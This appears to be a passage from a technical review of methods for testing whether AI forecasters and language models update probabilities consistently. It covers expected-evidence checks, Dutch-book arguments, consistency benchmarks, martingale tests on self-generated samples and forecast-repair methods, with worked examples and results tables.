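No published study appears to have measured excess movement in an AI system's repeated forecasts of the same real events. The experiments with biochemical data come closest, but laboratory results differ from news, much of which is irrelevant or repeats what the forecaster already knows. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that AI agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. This is an informed impression, and we can't infer from it whether their forecasts move too much or too little.

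Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A developer could choose a fixed list of questions, save one version of the system, and ask it every week for two independent forecasts for each question, with access to the news up to that date. The system would need to keep its earlier sources or be able to find them again. Questions that resolve early would stay in the sample at 0% or 100%.

The developer should also record the market price each week. If the gap between the price and the system's forecast predicts the next revision, the system is leaving out public information, as the weather forecasts did. A system that copies the current price would show no gap, so the developer must also run the system without access to markets to find out how well it responds to news on its own.

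## Checking expected evidence with conditional questions

Testers usually wait for news to see how a forecaster responds to it, but they can also ask her in advance how a particular piece of news would change her forecast. For an event $A$ and a piece of news $B$ that may or may not arrive, the tester asks for four probabilities: $P(A)$, $P(B)$, $P(A \mid B)$ and $P(A \mid \neg B)$. By conservation of expected evidence, the average of the last two, weighted by the probabilities of $B$ and $\neg B$, should equal $P(A)$.

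For example, a model assigns a 40% probability to an inflation report below 2%. It puts the probability of an interest rate cut by June at 80% if the report is below 2% and 30% otherwise. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, or 50%. If the model's direct forecast of a rate cut is 60%, its answers imply that this forecast will fall by ten percentage points on average once the report is released.

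A bettor who can trade at these prices is sure to make money. He sells the model a ticket that pays $1 if rates fall, for $0.60. He then buys two conditional tickets that also pay $1 if rates fall. One costs $0.80 and is canceled and refunded if $B$ does not happen, and the other costs $0.30 and is canceled and refunded if $B$ happens. He also buys a ticket that pays $0.50 if $B$ happens, for $0.20.

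| What happens | Ticket sold on $A$ | $A$ given $B$ | $A$ given not $B$ | Half ticket on $B$ | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low inflation, rate cut | −0.40 | +0.20 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Low inflation, no cut | +0.60 | −0.80 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Higher inflation, rate cut | −0.40 | 0 | +0.70 | −0.20 | +0.10 |
| Higher inflation, no cut | +0.60 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.20 | +0.10 |

The profit is always the gap between the stated 60% and the implied 50%.

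This check averages over the forecaster's own probabilities, so it tests whether they are consistent with one another. The forecaster who was wrong about how many coins in the bag were biased would pass it, even though her recorded revisions drift. The tester needs neither outcomes nor a long series of forecasts.

But the check covers only the updates that a forecaster says she would make. Goldstein's refundable ticket showed that a conditional probability doesn't commit anyone to a future opinion. Before the toss, the forecaster who overreacts to heads might correctly give 0.615 as her probability conditional on heads, pass the check, and then answer 0.70 when she sees heads. Real news also tends to include more than the fact that $B$ occurred, such as how far inflation fell, so even a good forecaster may not end up exactly at her earlier conditional answer. A developer can save the conditional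 answers and compare them with the forecasts made after $B$ occurs.

### Ten checks on forecasting questions

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran this check and nine others on language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took 242 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, and generated another 1,000 from news articles. GPT-4o then combined them into groups of logically related questions. To avoid absurd combinations, the researchers had a model rate how relevant the questions were to each other and kept the 200 highest-rated combinations for each check. Another model call rejected groups without the intended logical structure. In one expected-evidence group, the questions are whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and how the answer depends on whether the Democrats win the House of Representatives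 in 2026.

Each model answered every question separately. To score the answers, Paleka and colleagues imagined a trader betting against them. At fixed prices the trader could make unlimited profits by betting more, so they used a market whose prices move as he trades. Moving the price of an event from $F$ to $p$ earns him $\log p - \log F$ if the event happens and $\log(1-p) - \log(1-F)$ if it doesn't. The violation is the largest total profit that he can guarantee across the whole group. For an event and its negation it is

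$$-2\log\Big(\sqrt{F(x)\,(1-F(\neg x))} + \sqrt{(1-F(x))\,F(\neg x)}\Big).$$

Answers of 50% and 60% give a violation of 0.01, which was the limit for passing. Answers of 89% and 1% are also ten points off a total of 100%, but their violation is 0.057 because an error counts for more near 0% or 100%. The interest-rate example is just over the limit.

The table shows how often OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, exceeded the limit. It also shows the correlation between violations and Brier scores across all the models that did better than always answering 50%. A positive correlation means that less consistent models tended to be less accurate.

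| Requirement | o1-mini failures: platform questions | o1-mini failures: news questions | Correlation: platform questions | Correlation: news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ and not-$P$ sum to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get equal answers | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If $P$ implies $Q$, $Q$ is at least as likely | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| $P$ plus $Q$ equals "$P$ or $Q$" plus "$P$ and $Q$" | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
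| "$P$ and $Q$" lies within its limits | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "$P$ or $Q$" lies within its limits | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "$P$ or $Q$" equals $P$ plus "$Q$ but not $P$" | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| $P$ times "$Q$ given $P$" equals "$P$ and $Q$" | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The expected-evidence check was one of the worst predictors of accuracy. Under a second measure, which divides each gap by the size expected from sampling noise, the check's correlation was 0.77 on the platform questions but only 0.06 on the news questions. The check based on the multiplication rule for conditional probabilities was a good predictor on both sets.

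One possible reason is that expected evidence is easy to satisfy without thinking about $B$. A model that ignores the House elections will give the same answer to all three questions about the space industry and pass. A forecaster who always answers 50% also passes, but she fails the multiplication rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

These correlations come from a small set of forecasters, many of them versions of the same few models, and better models may be better at both tasks. But general ability doesn't seem to explain the correlations fully. Error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, correlated with Brier scores at only 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions.

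Random variation between answers also produces violations. If each of the four answers in the interest-rate example has independent noise with a standard deviation of five points, the gap has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. A forecaster who is consistent on average would then show a gap of ten points or more about 13% of the time. A tester looking for systematic errors should keep the sign of each gap so that independent noise averages out across many groups of questions. Noise doesn't average out in the trader's guaranteed profit because that profit is never negative.

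### Separate conversations and newer models

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) show that the rate of inconsistency depends on whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. They tested simple rules, such as the requirement that the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives sum to 100%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, violation rates exceeded 50% for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

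If a model's first three answers to an expected-evidence test are in its context, it can calculate the fourth from them. Passing the test in one conversation therefore shows that the model can apply the rule, but it may still give contradictory forecasts to two users who ask related questions separately.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much each of 15 models contradicted itself across separate answers. They asked for the probabilities that a share's next daily return would fall in various ranges, and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures had a correlation of 0.91.

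Adding a relevant news headline to the prompt made GPT-OSS-120B's answers less coherent, and adding irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. So if a tester adds $B$ to a prompt as news, the longer prompt may cause some of the change in the answer.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

A model can pass the expected-evidence check even if its two conditional answers are too close together or too far apart. For example, its estimate of a rate cut might rise only from 50% to 51% given a low inflation report, even though it also rates such reports as far more common before rate cuts. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of mismatch in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* by measuring priors, likelihoods and posteriors separately.

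In one of their examples, the text concerns a speaker's favourite author. The prior is the probability that the model gives to the words "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare" as the continuation. The likelihood is the probability that it gives to "I prefer reading social observers" after text naming one of the authors. The posterior is the probability of each name after text containing that preference. For authors $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' theorem requires

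$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}.$$

The left side is the update the model makes, and the right side is the update implied by its own likelihoods. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two, computed here over 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and preceding text.

The coefficient rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.14 billion parameters, to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion. Across all the models, its correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.91.

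Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because the average squared difference between the two sides favors uninformed models. A model that gives every word the same probability has updates of zero on both sides, so its error is zero. But a correlation ignores the overall size of the updates. The underreacting forecaster in Augenblick and Rabin's model, whose updates are half as large as they should be on the logarithmic scale, would have a correlation of 1 even though her estimates drift.

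If a model updates as much as its own likelihoods require, the slope of its actual updates against the required ones is 1. Among the models with published slopes, it was between 0.30 and 0.48, so their updates were less than half as large as required. Noise in the likelihoods, rather than true underreaction, may explain this. Each likelihood is the probability of a whole phrase, which depends on wording as well as meaning. The effect of wording adds noise to the required updates, and this flattens the slope. Imran and colleagues found that the slope was lowest for the least probable phrases, which fits this explanation.

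These models had been trained only to predict text, and they answered without reasoning. Filbry and colleagues ran a related test on newer models using a game of twenty questions about animals. They compared a model's beliefs after several answers with those implied by its probabilities for each answer. Without reasoning, the two diverged after a few questions, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten.

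### Which forecast to change

A violation shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which. In the interest-rate example, the model could restore consistency by lowering its probability of a rate cut to 50%, by raising its probability of low inflation to 60%, or by raising its probability of a cut after higher inflation to 47%. (Changing only the 80% can't work, because it would have to become 105%.)

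Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that changes all the answers a little. Given a question, it generates a group of related questions, collects the model's answers, treats them as prices, and calculates where the trader in their scoring method would move them. It then returns the new price for the original question. In the example, answers of 60%, 40%, 80% and 30% become about 55%, 42%, 83% and 34%, which agree with one another, and the system answers 55%.

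The trader profits whatever happens, so the new prices always have a better total logarithmic score than the old ones. But this guarantee applies to the prices as a group, and ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of them. If the original answer was right and the related ones were wrong, the adjustment makes the returned answer worse.

The adjusted answers aren't automatically consistent with each other either, because the system builds a different group for each question. If a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% for three successive paraphrases, adjusting the first two gives about 55% and 65%. Repeating the procedure shrinks the gap but quickly becomes expensive. Applying all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and repeating them to a depth of four would cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini.

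The experiments therefore used only a few checks. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds:

| Check used for repair | Negation violation | Expected-evidence violation | Multiplication-rule violation | Average over ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
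| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair made the forecasts more consistent on the check it used. Repairing forecasts with the negation check made them less accurate and doubled their violations of the multiplication rule. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on the other checks. Their conclusion is fair for the method overall, but repairing forecasts with the expected evidence check reduced the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score.

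I doubt that better reasoning about evidence explains this improvement. The repair combines the original answer with answers to related questions, which reduces random error. Repairing paraphrases also improved accuracy almost as much. A comparison with the plain average of several answers to the original question would have helped settle this.

### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for a different repair method. In its example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which can't both be right. The smallest change that removes the contradiction sets both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change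 makes it worse.

Even in the second case, the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. For rules about sums and orderings, moving to the nearest consistent forecasts never increases the total squared distance from the true probabilities. But any single forecast can get worse, as with ArbitrageForecaster.

Their system reads the reasoning behind each forecast to decide which one deserves more trust. Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions for each original question, including its negation, a set of exhaustive alternatives and a chain of increasingly general events. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question with reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then reads the whole group and revises every forecast. Its training gives about equal weight to the Brier score on the original questions, consistency within the group, and closeness to the first forecasts.

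They tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, after the models' training data ended. The Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. The table gives changes relative to GPT-5.1's first forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums | Violations of ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
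| Ten runs of the same question instead of related ones | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that consistency alone doesn't make forecasts accurate. GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction but made the forecasts worse. It saw only the questions and the first probabilities, not the reasons behind them.

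The full method improved both accuracy and consistency, but the gain in accuracy didn't come from the consistency. Training without the consistency penalty gave the same accuracy within sampling error, as did replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the original question. Removing the reasons eliminated most of the gain. The full method's accuracy advantage over a plain average of ten runs could also be due to chance (p = 0.21). The related questions and the penalty mainly made the forecasts agree with each other, which is still useful to someone who bases several decisions on them. The method does not cover conditional questions, so it may leave violations of conservation of expected evidence in place.

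Training for accuracy can also improve consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark.

*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports better results from repairs that use judgement as well as logic. In its example, an agent puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. These forecasts are logically consistent, but they imply a 7 in 8 chance that any such invasion would include Austria. A model looked for implausible combinations like this in nine agents' forecasts on 1,430 questions and changed them. All nine agents' Brier scores improved, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, but only four of the improvements were statistically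 significant.

FutureSearch also uses the average size of these changes as a label-free measure of consistency. This measure ranked the agents much as their accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.85. But the reviewer uses its own knowledge of the world to recognise implausible forecasts. An agent may need few changes because it agrees with the reviewer, so the measure partly reflects the reviewer's forecasting ability.

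## Language models predicting from their own samples

A conditional question tests how a model would respond to one piece of news. A tester can also have the model generate the new data itself. She gives it ten coin tosses, has it sample the next toss from its own probabilities, adds that toss to the prompt as if it were real, and has it predict again. She repeats this for many tosses in many separate runs, then checks whether the average prediction across runs has changed. The model has received no new outside information, so for suitable data the average should stay the same.

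*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied this test to in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. A popular explanation is that the model approximates Bayesian inference about the process that produced the examples. Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of its 100 trial patients. To decide whether to stop the trial, the company has a language model generate the remaining results many times. If the model's predictions drift as it conditions on its own output, its forecast for a patient depends on whether she comes next or last.

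### Exchangeable data

Data are exchangeable if every ordering is equally probable. Tosses of one coin are exchangeable even when nobody knows its bias, because heads, heads, tails is as likely as tails, heads, heads. Daily temperatures are not exchangeable, because a warm day tends to follow another warm day.

Write $z_i = 1$ if toss $i$ lands heads, and let $P_n$ be the model's probability of heads on the next toss after $n$ tosses. If the model generates toss $n+1$ itself, then

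$$E[P_{n+1} \mid z_1,\dots,z_n] = P(z_{n+2}=1 \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) = P(z_{n+1}=1 \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) = P_n.$$

The first equality is the law of iterated expectations, and it holds for any language model that samples from its own probabilities. The second swaps tosses $n+1$ and $n+2$, which is valid only if the tosses are exchangeable under the model. "The next toss" is a different event each time, so without exchangeability the model's successive predictions are not predictions of one fixed quantity.

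A Bayesian starts out thinking every bias of the coin is equally likely, then sees seven heads in ten tosses. By the formula from BayesBench, her probability of heads is now 8/12, or 66.7%.

| Generated toss | Its probability | Next prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 66.7% | 9/13 = 69.2% |
| Tails | 33.3% | 8/13 = 61.5% |

The weighted average of the two later predictions is 66.7% again.

She passes even if her prior is wrong. Suppose she starts with a prejudice worth ten extra heads, so that she predicts 18/22, or 81.8%. She then generates heads 81.8% of the time, and her next prediction still averages 81.8%. On real tosses of a fair coin, her predictions would drift downwards. Here she uses the same probabilities to generate the data and to predict it, so the coin's real frequency doesn't affect the result, and passing is almost no evidence about the coin. The tester can also repeat the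 test from the same ten tosses any number of times, whereas the Martingale Score of He and colleagues has to pool different questions.

The test does detect a model whose predictions are inconsistent with one another. For example, a model might compute the correct probability of heads, initially 66.7%, and then always add two percentage points. It would generate slightly too many heads, count them as evidence, and raise its next prediction. The first generated toss raises the average prediction by only 0.15 points, but the drift reaches about 4 points after 90 tosses and about 9 after 990.

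A rational model can fail the test. A Bayesian who thinks the coin is wearing down in a way that favours heads should expect her predictions to rise. A model can also pass without being Bayesian about exchangeable data. One example is a forecaster who starts at 50% and after each toss moves a fifth of the way towards 100% for heads or 0% for tails. If the tosses are sampled from her own predictions, her next prediction equals her current one on average. But she ends at 48% after heads then tails and at 52% after tails then heads, although both orders contain the same evidence. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) proves that there are such martingales that no exchangeable model of coin tosses could produce. According to *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026), a predictor with the martingale property is guaranteed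 to produce exchangeable data only in the limit of a long sequence.

### Coins, numbers and patients

Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two versions of GPT-3 on three kinds of artificial data: tosses of a coin that lands heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time; numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1; and patient records in words, in which 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without one had a disease. For the coins and numbers, each model saw 20, 50 or 100 observations and then generated 200 continuations, either half or twice as long as the observed data. The prompt in these tests stated that the draws were independent and came from one distribution, so a model that treated the coin as changing was not following the prompt.

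Their first statistic is the average of the first half of the generated values minus the average of the second half. Their second checks whether a generated value predicts the next one better than it predicts a later one:

$$E\big[(z_{i+1} - z_{i+k})\,z_i\big] = 0.$$

A model that tends to repeat its last toss can pass the first check, because this tendency favors heads and tails equally, but it fails this one. Falck and colleagues compared both statistics with the range that a real Bayesian model produced on the same task.

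Most models stayed within that range on short continuations of the coin data, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more frequent on long continuations. Falck and colleagues extended the continuations to ten times the length of the data for the models they could run cheaply, and the generated tosses kept drifting towards heads.

The good short results are weak evidence. With 50 observed tosses and 200 continuations of 25 tosses, chance alone can produce a difference of 2.8 percentage points between the halves. A model that always added five points to the right answer would show a difference of about 1 point and pass. With continuations of 100 tosses, the same model would fail, even though the error in each prediction was unchanged, because the difference would be about 2.5 points and chance could explain only 1.4.

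Falck and colleagues preferred short continuations so that they wouldn't reject the Bayesian hypothesis merely because a model sometimes stopped following the sequence altogether. If the chance of this is 1% per toss, it will happen in 22% of continuations of 25 tosses and in 63% of those of 100. The researchers also removed outlying continuations before computing the statistics.

The other data gave clearer failures. When the mean was −1, every model except GPT-3.5 violated the property even on short continuations, though many appeared to pass when the mean was 0. GPT-3.5 instead generated numbers with too little variance. Their variance was 0.71, but a Bayesian who knows that the variance is 1 and is unsure of the mean must generate numbers with a variance of at least 1. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on the patient records.

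GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two models with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suspect that this training made the problem worse. Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on similar data helped, but the model still failed some checks.

They conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. That is a fair reading for these models and for data that the prompt describes as independent draws. The tests don't show whether a model is a good Bayesian about ordinary text, where order matters. The models are also several generations old.

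### Does averaging over orderings rescue the hypothesis?

In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply that the violations come from the models' design. A transformer, the type of network these models use, receives information about each token and its position, so the same seven heads and three tails in a different order are a different input. Chlon and colleagues argue that we should judge the model by its average performance over all orderings, and that by this standard it is close to the best possible predictor.

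In one experiment, an OpenAI model's probability for the next toss depended on the order of the earlier tosses. When the model was given the same 20 tosses in different orders, that probability had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With 200 tosses, the standard deviation was about 5 points.

Chlon and colleagues' evidence that positional information is the cause is weaker. They trained small models from scratch with and without it. As they predicted, the order of the tosses had essentially no effect on the models without it, but the standard deviation was at most 0.1 points even in the models with it. A transformer with positional information can evidently learn to ignore order almost completely, so the design alone doesn't explain an effect of 5 or 10 points in the commercial model. Training on text where order affects meaning is a more likely cause, although they did not test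 this.

Chlon and colleagues measure the violations by comparing the log-probability of a toss given all the earlier tosses with its log-probability when the most recent one is missing, then averaging the absolute difference. Torrielli (2025), in *"Bayesian in expectation" is not a theorem (yet)*, objects that this isn't the martingale property, which concerns a signed average over the model's own predictions. Even a perfect Bayesian wouldn't score zero, because she learns from the most recent toss. On the balanced sequences that Chlon and colleagues used, a Bayesian with no initial preference would score about 0.11 at ten tosses and 0.02 at fifty, while the OpenAI model scored 0.74 and 0.26. The model is clearly worse than the ideal, but learning alone would make the score decline with more data.

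Torrielli also argued that the first version did not derive its claim that the violations shrink in proportion to $\log n / n$. A revised version proves only an upper bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, under assumptions about how the network uses positions, and calls its evidence for the original rate modest.

The proposed remedy is to shuffle the data several times and average the predictions. With $k$ shuffles, the standard deviation due to order falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so 20 shuffles cut it by a factor of about 4.5. This makes the prediction more stable, but averaging independent predictions reduces the spread even when they centre on the wrong value.

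Averaging over orderings can't reconcile the hypothesis with Falck and colleagues' results. They reshuffled the observed data for every continuation in their drift tests, so the drift they found is already an average over many orderings. A prediction can also drift even if it ignores order completely. The model that always adds two points uses only the number of heads and tails, so shuffling the data doesn't change its predictions.

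The original hypothesis was that a language model reading one prompt predicts as a Bayesian would. Chlon and colleagues replace it with a weaker one, that averaged over many prompts, the model loses little accuracy compared with a Bayesian. Both could matter in practice, but someone who prompts the model once, with the data in one order, gets only a single prediction.

### Long-run frequencies as a posterior

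Self-generated samples can also reveal how uncertain a model is. If the Bayesian who has seen seven heads in ten tosses generates thousands more, the share of heads may settle at 58% in one run and 75% in another. Over many runs, these shares average 66.7% with a standard deviation of 13 points, and their distribution is her posterior for the coin's bias.

The same procedure works for a predictor with no explicit prior if its predictions form a martingale, because bounded martingales converge. Statisticians call the resulting distribution a martingale posterior, an idea that Fong, Holmes and Walker developed. *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026) describes it as turning inference into the task of filling in unobserved data.

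Falck and colleagues used shorter continuations to approximate this distribution for coin tosses. Its width should shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of observations $n$ grows. It shrank too slowly for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when given few observations.

### Answering the same question a hundred times

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, used multiple-choice questions instead of coins for the test. They asked a model to list 100 answers to one question, each a single letter drawn from its own probabilities for the options. Before each letter, they read the probabilities directly from the model rather than estimating them from samples. The prompt told the model to draw each answer independently. A model that did this perfectly would keep the same probabilities throughout and pass the test.

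Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Kim and colleagues compare this to the burn-in of a simulation, the early stretch that statisticians discard, and suggest that the list of past answers gradually gives the model information about its own uncertainty.

They acknowledge that a steady average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient. A model that copied its first answer 99 times would also have perfectly steady averages across runs, and its answers would even form a martingale, without the model having reflected on anything.

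They reduced the early drift in two ways. The first was to ask the question in the ordinary way up to five times and put those "seed" answers at the start of the list. The second was to train the model so that its early predictions match its later ones. If $\hat p^{(k)}$ is the model's average prediction $k$ answers ahead, the loss is

$$L = E_{k_1<k_2}\Big[H\big(\mathrm{sg}[\hat p^{(k_2)}],\; \hat p^{(k_1)}\big)\Big],$$

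where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which for a fixed target is smallest when the two distributions agree, and sg is the stop-gradient that Nikulkov used for reward models, so only the earlier prediction moves. Training compared predictions up to six answers ahead.

The trained models drifted much less on all three benchmarks. Kim and colleagues also prove that the predictions are close to a martingale when the loss is small enough, but the guarantee is loose. If the divergence between earlier and later predictions is 0.01, the probability of an answer can still shift by 7 percentage points.

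These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on TinyMMLU (general knowledge), ARC (science) and CommonsenseQA. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy: TinyMMLU | Accuracy: ARC | Accuracy: CommonsenseQA | Calibration error: TinyMMLU | Calibration error: ARC | Calibration error: CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
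| Ordinary single answer | 61.2% | 80.5% | 78.0% | 24.6 | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Long list, no seeds | 46.0% | 62.6% | 50.0% | 17.6 | 16.2 | 12.7 |
| Long list, five seeds | 61.2% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 12.8 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Trained, one seed | 62.3% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 12.3 | 19.4 | 11.4 |
| Trained, five seeds | 62.2% | 80.5% | 77.0% | 15.7 | 8.5 | 6.7 |

In the second row, the model had no seeds and settled into a stable belief that was 15 to 28 points less accurate than its ordinary answer. On these figures, stopping after one ordinary reply would have been more accurate, although Kim and colleagues describe the stable belief as the model's true one, which it fails to reach at the start.

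Seeds restored the accuracy, probably because they carry answers from the ordinary prompt into the list. Kim and colleagues argue that seeding leaves the model's average long-run belief unchanged. That would be true if the ordinary prompt and the list prompt gave the same probabilities, but accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 50% to 78% with seeding, which shows that they don't.

Training with five seeds improved calibration on all three benchmarks compared with the ordinary answer and left accuracy about the same. With one seed, calibration got worse on two of the three. A second model, OLMo 3 7B, improved less, and its calibration error on ARC barely changed (19.4 before, 19.2 after). The benchmarks had only 100 to 200 questions each, so differences of a few points could be chance. Kim and colleagues intended training to replace the seeds, but they report the trained models' accuracy only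 with seeds, so their results don't show whether it can.

Kim and colleagues conclude that reducing violations does not steadily improve calibration. There is no reason it should, since the loss contains no correct answers. They write that the method stabilises beliefs "regardless of their factual correctness".
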